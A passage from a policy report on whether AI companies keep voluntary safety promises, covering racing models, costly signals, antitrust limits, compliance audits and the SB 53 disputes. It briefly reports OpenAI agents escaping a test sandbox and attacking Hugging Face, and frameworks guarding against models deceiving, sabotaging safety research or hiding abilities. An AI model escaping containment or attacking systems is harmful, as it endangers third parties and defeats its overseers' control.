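- a better outcome when both cooperate (the 30s in the table)
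- a smaller loss from cooperating alone (the 5s)
- a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (the 40s)
- a worse outcome when both race (the 15s)

In the table above, confidence alone does not stop Northgate from racing, because racing is worth an extra 10 to it even if it is certain that Calder will hold back. The payoffs have to change too. Askell and colleagues expected regulation, liability and customers to change them partly, but thought all three were weaker for AI than for older products.

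Their conclusions depend on at least a moderate advantage to being first, which they acknowledged might not exist. They assumed, as a deliberate worst case, that companies care only about profit, and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also assumed that each company understands exactly what the other is doing. In one respect their model is too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating. Very rapid progress would weaken this incentive to cooperate, since a company that wins decisively has little to fear from later retaliation.

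### Conditional promises and outside checks

Suppose only Northgate promises to hold back, and its expected loss from cheating is 12 (*p* = 0.6 and *L* = 20). It keeps its word and gets 5, while Calder races and gets 40. Without the promise, Northgate would have gotten 15. So a company has good reason to avoid an unconditional promise that is strong enough to bind it.

Now suppose that each company instead promises, "If you hold back, I will." Racing breaks this promise only if the other company holds back. A company that breaks it can expect 28 (40 minus 12), less than the 30 it would get by holding back. If both race, neither breaks its promise, and each gets 15. Both companies holding back and both racing are outcomes that can last, because each company will do what it expects the other to do.

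Which one happens depends on *t*, each company's confidence that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 30 with probability *t* and 5 otherwise, while racing is worth 28 with probability *t* and 15 otherwise. Northgate therefore needs to be at least 83% confident in Calder. When racing gains a company the same amount whatever its rival does, as it does here, the condition simplifies to

*t* × *p* × *L* ≥ *g*

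A conditional promise protects Northgate from being the only one to hold back, but it makes cooperation depend on trust as well as detection. Outside verification can help with both. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the confidence Northgate needs from 83% to 56%. If the same evaluator also inspects Calder and reports before Northgate has to decide, Northgate's confidence may approach certainty.

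Verification cannot help if the prize for cheating exceeds the penalty, or if the evaluator's report arrives after the cheater has won the market. Some companies may not want mutual restraint. If Calder were far behind, mutual restraint might be worth only 10 to it, because it would lock in Northgate's lead. Calder would then prefer to race even if it could trust Northgate completely.

The most likely obstacle is perhaps a third developer that promises nothing and admits no inspectors. If Northgate's condition is that *all* its serious rivals hold back, one such company releases both Northgate and Calder from their promises. The competitor clauses in several safety frameworks create this risk.

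### Information and punishment in a race

Verification requires companies to reveal information, and an earlier model suggests that revealing some kinds of information could do harm. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Ability is assigned at random, and each team chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of care, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability that its AI works safely instead of causing a disaster.

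They found that danger increases with enmity, meaning how much a team minds another team's success, and usually with the number of teams. Surprisingly, it can also increase when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. When two teams of maximum enmity compete and ability counts about as much as cutting corners, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and 67% if both know everyone's. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks, whereas a team that knows nothing about ability takes an average level of care.

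Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single race with one winner, equal enmity between all teams, and no promises, inspectors or laws, so these percentages are not forecasts. Their result still helps in designing audits, because it concerns knowledge of rivals' *abilities*, whereas the parties to a promise need to know about each other's *conduct*. An evaluator could confirm that Northgate completed its tests without revealing how capable its model is. METR's November findings on the speed of Anthropic's progress concern ability and might encourage competitors to hurry. But the public needs some of this information to judge the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

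*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds voluntary commitments to a model of a race to develop AI. Each of two developers can work safely, which is slower and costs more, or unsafely, which is faster but may cause a disaster that destroys that developer's winnings. Before they start, each can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer then works unsafely, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that never committed is not punished. Over many rounds, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

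In the main example, unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work. If the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers would collectively do better by working safely, but competition pushes them to take the risk. Commitments backed by punishment made unsafe work less common in this "dilemma zone". They worked best when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher only a little. When the punisher slowed itself as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers made commitments and broke them.

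Despite the title, the commitments in this model are voluntary only until a developer makes them. After that, someone can punish a breach, so they are not self-commitments. The model also has no equivalent of *p*, because a developer cannot hide a breach. Both assumptions make commitments look more reliable in the model than an announcement on a company's own website would be.

A more serious problem is that Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses when they measure the common good in their model. By that measure, unsafe work is collectively desirable when the risk of disaster is below 33%. If a disaster also harmed people outside the industry, safe work would be worth requiring at much lower risks. Han and colleagues argue that punishing all unsafe work would stifle useful innovation, but this argument depends on leaving those people out.

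### Cheap statements and costly signals

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, addresses how outsiders can tell which promises are serious before anyone has had a chance to break them. It starts from the idea that words alone reveal little about intent, since a company that intends to race can praise safety as warmly as one that intends to hold back. A *costly signal* is a statement or action for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to follow through. CSET distinguishes four kinds, using the classification from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), and each affects Northgate's later decision differently.

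| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI | Effect on the later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Raises *L* |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Building large testing facilities | Little, because the money is already gone |
| Instalment costs | In the future | Continuing verification of AI systems | Raises *p* while it lasts |
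| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them | Investing in more interpretable models | Lowers *g* if the company recovers the money only by following through |

A company can therefore show that it is sincere now without binding its future conduct. Patell and Guest point out that a government's intentions may change as its officials do, or as it gains power. A company's intentions may also change when it replaces its chief executive or prepares to sell shares.

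The CSET paper argued that OpenAI's detailed safety document for GPT-4 had done little to signal restraint, because the hugely popular launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. By contrast, the paper presented Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude, as a successful costly signal, since Anthropic had given up an early launch.

Toner was also on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained to her about the paper's criticism of OpenAI and told colleagues the paper could harm the company during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later said he had lied to other directors to try to remove her after the paper came out. Altman has said he disagrees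 with her recollection. The dispute had other causes, and the paper was probably not the main one.

Altman's reported reaction is some evidence that *L* is not zero, since he apparently thought a few critical pages from a think tank could damage OpenAI. It also suggests that *p* depends partly on whether insiders can criticise the company and keep their positions.

### What a joint report can change

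A joint report can affect most of the quantities in the model, though it can't fine anyone. It may help most by defining what counts as a breach. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The promise is conditional and has a very high *g*, and OpenAI can always argue that a rival is not value-aligned or not yet close. When nobody can say what would break a promise, *p* is close to zero however many inspectors there are. A joint report could propose a test for "close" and name someone other than OpenAI to apply it.

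A joint report can also make expectations common knowledge. Employees who think they are alone in objecting to a broken promise may keep quiet. If they, their colleagues and the company's customers have all read what to expect in a report with well-known signatories, they are more likely to object together, which raises *L*. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that companies may not start cooperating until they know they share a concern. A report signed by staff from several developers could raise *t* in this way. The effect may be small, because signatures given in a personal capacity show what the staff think but not what their employers will do.

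A report raises *p* if it leads companies to admit evaluators who can publish what they find. It can also lower *g*, by describing a faster way to run a test or by encouraging developers to share safety research. If a test takes three days instead of three weeks, a company has much less to gain by skipping it.

A badly written report can have the opposite effect. If it recommends only "appropriate" testing, Northgate can run a weak test, cite the report and escape criticism it would otherwise have faced.

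### The antitrust limit

Northgate and Calder could escape the prisoner's dilemma by signing a contract, and Han and colleagues suggest using contracts to enforce safety agreements, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's briefing from October 2026, warns that US courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which would raise serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

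In September 2026, after the heads of rival companies had publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They object only to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to act. So a joint statement that creates shared expectations may later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The claim is untested, and petitioning a government is very different from dividing up a market.

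Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning that it could protect large developers from new competitors.

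Current and former officials disagree less about ordinary safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. A 2014 government statement on sharing information about cyberattacks offers a model, since it covers technical threats and defences but not prices, output or business plans. Companies could probably exchange warnings about dangerous model behaviour on similar terms. Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

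The wording of an agreement may therefore matter. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies should have emphasized joint safety protocols and presented slower releases only as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe eventually increases output and is therefore good for competition. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views and describes a European case that shows why competition law can be good for safety. Carmakers that had cooperated on cleaner exhaust technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid fines of about $1 billion. AI companies that write a joint standard could likewise end up treating its minimum requirements as the most they need to do.

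In the model, antitrust law makes it risky for Northgate and Calder to agree on the outcome they both prefer. They can still each make their own promises and admit evaluators, who would report on each company's conduct without revealing its plans. A law that required both to complete the same tests would avoid most of the problem, because neither would need the other's consent.

### Three predictions

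Outsiders can't measure *g*, *p* or *L* in dollars, but they can often tell which of two promises is easier to check or more expensive to keep. These comparisons are enough to make three testable predictions.

1. **Companies will keep promises that outsiders can check without the company's help more often than equally expensive promises about internal conduct.** Anyone can see whether a company published a safety framework by a given date, but not whether it monitors every AI agent it runs internally. Researchers could have graders rate how visible each promise is, without knowing whether the company kept it, and then compare those ratings with compliance scores. If hidden promises turned out to fare just as well, conscience or habit would explain companies' conduct better than fear of discovery. The researchers would need inside access to find out, since a broken promise that nobody discovers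 looks like a kept one.

2. **Companies will weaken promises to delay shortly before those promises would require a delay.** The gain from escaping a promise is greatest when a model is nearly ready and a rival is close, and rewriting a policy is usually cheaper than breaking it. Policy changelogs and release dates are public, so researchers can check whether such changes cluster before major launches or before a model reaches a capability threshold. Changes spread evenly through the year, or tightened rules just before launches, would count against the prediction.

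3. **A conditional promise will delay a model only when outsiders can verify the conduct of every close rival.** If even one serious competitor admits no evaluators, the others will say that their condition has not been met and go ahead. A company that cited its conditional promise and held back a profitable model for months, while an uninspected rival was about to release an equivalent one, would be a clear counterexample.

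## Audits of whether companies keep their promises

In theory, companies should keep promises more often when outsiders can check them. Testing this requires finding out which promises companies have kept, usually by comparing each promise with what the company has published about itself. This method lets a few researchers cover many companies, but they can't easily tell a broken promise from one that a company kept without writing about it.

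### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method on eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The promises were very general, and the White House never defined what would count as keeping them.

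Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the original text. They searched only the blog posts, research papers, model documentation and policies that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and zero if the documents fell short or the researchers found nothing. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

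One indicator was based on the commitment to protect model weights, which includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The researchers gave Anthropic a zero because its Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically state that Anthropic restricted access to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft each got a point for describing secure research environments with access controls. Anthropic may well have restricted access too, since its policy mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats, but its documents weren't specific enough to earn the point.

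On average, the 16 companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
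| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on major social problems | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 17% average for model weights, with 11 companies at zero, comes from the paper's abstract. The detailed score table gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. The companies did badly on this commitment by either figure. The overall average of 53% includes Palantir's points.

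The 92% at the top of the table is too high, because half the companies made no image or sound models and got full marks for having nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84%. Anthropic got four of its 24 points for having nothing to label.

Some individual scores also appear to be wrong. Amazon got a zero for external red-teaming because the researchers found no relevant evidence, yet in their note on a different indicator they mention that Amazon reported using it. One such error changes a company's total by about three percentage points, so differences that small between companies mean little.

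Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and scored 74% on average, against 41% for the other companies. The researchers accepted membership as evidence for two indicators on sharing information, which explains at most 7 of the roughly 33 percentage points between the groups. The rest of the gap may reflect how much more the largest developers publish.

Some companies had already said they had kept their promises. Meta, for example, counted its public documentation as sharing information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its bounty programme without saying whether it covered AI. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach of listing each promise on a web page next to what the company has done about it, though they didn't accept every claim on the page.

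### What the scores miss

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence of it, and so scored badly. Companies have the strongest case for secrecy about how they protect model weights, because a detailed description might help a thief. But at least one company published enough to satisfy each indicator on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

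The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI got a point for outside red-teaming, but it had already let outsiders test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before signing the commitments. Every company got a point for reporting what its models could do, which companies do anyway to attract customers. Researchers could test this better by scoring the same companies on documents from before July 2023, or by comparing them with companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done, and in particular what they changed.

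A company could also earn a point while doing things that conflicted with its promise. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with organisations that fight child abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers chose this lenient standard because "protecting children" was too vague to support a stricter one.

The authors were at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. Rishi Bommasani had a Stanford fellowship and had worked separately on the EU Code of Practice, and Kevin Klyman later joined the government. They disclosed all of this, an improvement on the 2024 article by Bommasani and others that Casper and colleagues criticised for undisclosed company ties.

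### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a 34-question survey on matters that public documents rarely cover, such as whistleblower protection and the internal use of models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

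| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

These grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. A company that promised a great deal and did half of it might score higher than one that promised nothing and did nothing. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. The reviewers said these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

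Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But they would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its index, partly because the company ran a broad set of tests. Six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, one of those tests got out of control and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The risk assessment indicators cover how thoroughly a company tests its models and whether outsiders take part, but not whether the company can contain a dangerous model during a test. A company can therefore earn a good grade for tests that create a risk.

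The institute promotes AI legislation at state and federal level, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research*, and its indicators include whether companies engage with such laws and whether they answer its survey. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The outside panel is some protection against bias, though the institute chose its members. They include David Krueger, who co-wrote the critique of "evidence-based" AI policy; Robert Trager of GovAI; and Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored California's SB 53. Because individual grades are confidential, readers can't check whether any one reviewer lowered a company's average.

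### Tracking the Seoul and G7 promises

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easy to audit, since anyone can look for the document. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list had full frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. The following summer, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. It also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Such a tracker reliably shows whether a company published a framework, but someone has to read the document to judge whether it contains the thresholds and safeguards the company promised.

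The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire to go with it. Companies answer 39 questions about their own practices, such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first round using all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, 110 survey responses from people who might use the reports, and interviews with some of the people involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, with nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Some wrote as AI developers and others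 as AI users, and several marked questions as not applicable.

The answers vary so much that a reader can hardly compare two companies, although comparison was one of the framework's stated aims. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing the reports helped some companies coordinate internally. They were fairly sympathetic to the framework and wanted to improve it, recommending stronger checks on the information. One co-author, Karen Kornbluh, is a former US ambassador to the OECD.

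Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 organisations that had taken part in the reporting framework, and some objected to the researchers' idea of ranking or scoring the reports. A ranking might be unfair to companies whose businesses differ, but without some common standard, a company can satisfy the framework just by answering the questions.

### Lapses and repairs

Scores show how many promises a company can document. Individual lapses show more clearly what happens when it misses one.

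| Company | Promise | Lapse | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test models at least every three months | Finished one round three days late, as it disclosed in October 2024 | It lengthened the interval to six months |
| Google | Report publicly on new models | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card | It published a card in April |
| OpenAI | Report publicly on new models | Released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card | It said the model was not at the frontier and needed none |
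| Z.ai | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Still had none in mid-2026 | No repair by then |
| xAI | Follow its own safety policy | Broke it with Grok Code Fast 1, soon after publishing the policy in August 2025 | A watchdog made the breach public |

Google said that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. The model card appeared after a short delay, but a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, and by then they already were.

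Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on how one reads the White House text, and nobody was responsible for deciding which reading was right. For the first seven signatories, the commitments covered models more powerful than any "currently released", including GPT-4. OpenAI's answer fails if "currently" means July 2023, because a better model than GPT-4 would then be covered, but it is reasonable if the standard rises as the industry advances.

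The xAI case is more straightforward because the company had recently written the rules itself. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch, a group that follows developers' safety practices, found the violation in the company's own documents. It seems that either nobody at xAI checked the model against the policy before release, or somebody did and the company released it anyway.

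Companies fixed the lapses that were easy to fix. Google only had to finish a document. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, which made the same lapse less likely but also lowered the standard. An auditor who checked only compliance with the current policy would miss that change, so a good audit also has to track changes to the promise.

### Disputes under SB 53

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first public allegation of this kind against a company, and it came within six weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026.

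OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. Its framework required safeguards against such models acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model lacked it. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

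The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI accepted that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the framework's wording was unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

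OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the company explained it at an awkward time. SB 53 allows developers to amend their frameworks, so OpenAI could easily have rewritten the ambiguous rule before the release, which would have left much less to argue about.

The law also gives companies a reason to word their rules vaguely. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, legislators exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company with an ambiguous rule can more easily argue that its interpretation was reasonable. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm, and dropped the requirement that companies publicly disclose the risks of models they use internally. The state receives confidential summaries of companies'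 risk assessments for those models.

The effect of these limits became clear in July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law requires developers to tell the state within 15 days about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong, though he said the work wasn't finished. By August, OpenAI was asking the state for more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

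California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November after issuing a subpoena in September. According to press accounts, the case rests on public nuisance and consumer protection law, not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. His office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

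OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. It said it had published detailed reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit could still give voluntary promises more legal force. Bonta argues that OpenAI's statements about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and he wants the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If a court agrees, a company could face legal penalties for a deceptive safety promise, even if no AI law required it to make one. That would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but cautious lawyers might also advise them to make fewer.

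California is still deciding how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, advises the state to build its capacity to evaluate companies and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some people who worked on the report have already moved to the government or company side of such audits. One contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The report lists all these moves next to the authors' names.

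### Visible and hidden promises

In the White House study, companies averaged 64% for public reporting and 17% for protecting model weights, which they do out of sight. This gap fits the prediction that companies keep the promises outsiders can check, but it could reflect the scoring method instead. A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so if every company had guarded its weights perfectly and written nothing about it, the average would have been zero.

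A fairer test uses only promises that outsiders would see a company keep, such as rewarding people who report flaws. A company has to advertise a reward programme for it to work, so if researchers can't find one, it probably doesn't exist. Companies averaged only 34% on this commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations, which outsiders could find just as easily.

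Making a promise visible is therefore not enough to make companies keep it. Companies have more reason to publish a list of capabilities, which helps sell a model, than a safety evaluation, which costs money and may contain bad news. This suggests that an auditor who ignores cost will overestimate the effect of visibility, but it doesn't refute the prediction, which compares promises that are equally expensive to keep.

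Evidence from inside the companies fits the prediction better. At the time, outsiders could not have seen OpenAI's and Anthropic's training errors, or the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. But these cases became public because something went wrong or because the company looked for errors. Nobody publishes a report when a company keeps a promise that outsiders can't check, so these cases can't show how often companies break such promises.

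The pause pledges fit less well. They were among the most visible promises in the industry, yet four companies publicly weakened or dropped them. Their visibility may still have discouraged those companies from breaking them secretly.

Audits of public documents also favor companies that keep quiet about their failures over those that report them. KQED pointed out in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped from a test, and that similar escapes may have happened elsewhere.

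Embedded evaluators could run a better test. Before looking at any records, METR could choose ten Anthropic promises that outsiders can check and ten that they can't, with the two groups roughly matched by cost. It would then check internal records for all twenty and publish how many in each group the company had kept. Apollo Research could do the same at OpenAI, but it would need a broader agreement than its current one.

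## Experiments and the record of older industries

Audits can establish whether a company documented what it promised, but critics of joint reports also worry that promises may make the public and legislators less interested in passing a law, and that company money may bias the research behind the advice. Researchers have tested both ideas in experiments, mostly outside AI, by randomly choosing which participants to tell about a promise or a funder. The chemical, nuclear power, medical and social media industries are also old enough to show how company promises and company-funded research turned out.

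### Whether a promise weakens support for law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They asked participants how much they supported strict laws, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described something companies could do voluntarily and asked again. In the packaging example, either all or half of the companies would use containers with either 70% or 30% recycled content.

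Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced all three groups' support for the stricter law, most of all when every company joined. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations based on these results, in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies took the weaker measure, and 4% when all took the stronger one. When half the companies took part, the success rate fell only slightly from 68%. An industry acting together on the weaker measure could therefore get about four-fifths of the political benefit of the stronger one with less than half the recycled plastic.

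Fewer people changed their minds than these percentages suggest, because the percentages count simulated political contests, where a small shift in opinion can turn many narrow wins into narrow losses. The respondents also reacted to a description, so they had no chance to find out later that the companies had failed to deliver.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) found a similar effect outside packaging and outside the United States, using a national referendum on how companies behave in other countries.

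*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found in two studies that corporate action can increase support for legislation, depending on a person's politics. Its examples included sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. When a large company changes its practice, people may conclude that the issue is serious enough to need a law.

The two results may be compatible because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about stricter ones. If that explains the difference, a promise makes it easier to pass a law with the same content and harder to pass a tougher one. The history of safety frameworks fits this pattern. California made large developers publish frameworks, which the leading ones already did, but it didn't require licences or a pause. That is only one case, and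 legislators had other reasons to be cautious.

Participation matters more in AI because the industry has so few leading companies. The White House commitments that Wang and colleagues scored were vague but covered most of the best-known American developers. If AI follows the same pattern as packaging, those commitments would have reduced demand for strict laws more than a much more detailed promise from a single company.

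Nobody appears to have tested this with AI companies' promises. The closest experiment is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

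Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, but only about 3 points more likely to choose one that put governments in charge. The preference for government appeared in the United States, Britain, Germany and China. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. A well-publicised promise from the whole industry might eliminate a preference this slight.

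But Americans may be too suspicious for such a promise to work. In June 2026, Verasight polled 1,690 US adults about regulations that the AI industry had proposed (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). About 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure.

Companies can probably win some trust by being open. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had people judge short descriptions of AI companies. Transparency and benevolence, which included accountability to society, raised trust the most. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI, so winning trust may not reduce support for regulation.

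An inexpensive survey experiment could test this directly. Researchers could tell some respondents that one, half or all of the developers had promised to admit outside auditors, and vary whether anyone checks that the promise is kept. They could then measure support for a law requiring the same audits and for a stricter law, such as licensing. If the promise raised support for the audit law and lowered support for the stricter one, it would explain both sets of earlier results.

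### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

A survey experiment measures opinions for a few minutes. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what happened to actual pollution over a decade.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes covering pollution, safety and relations with local communities. Companies had to accept the codes to remain members, but during the programme's first decade the association did not punish those that ignored them.

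*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, relative to what one would expect of similar plants.

The members already differed from other companies, so this comparison alone can't show that the programme was to blame. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that participation reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion makes the news and harms the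 whole industry's reputation, while few people notice a slightly dirtier discharge. That would fit the prediction that companies keep the promises outsiders can check.

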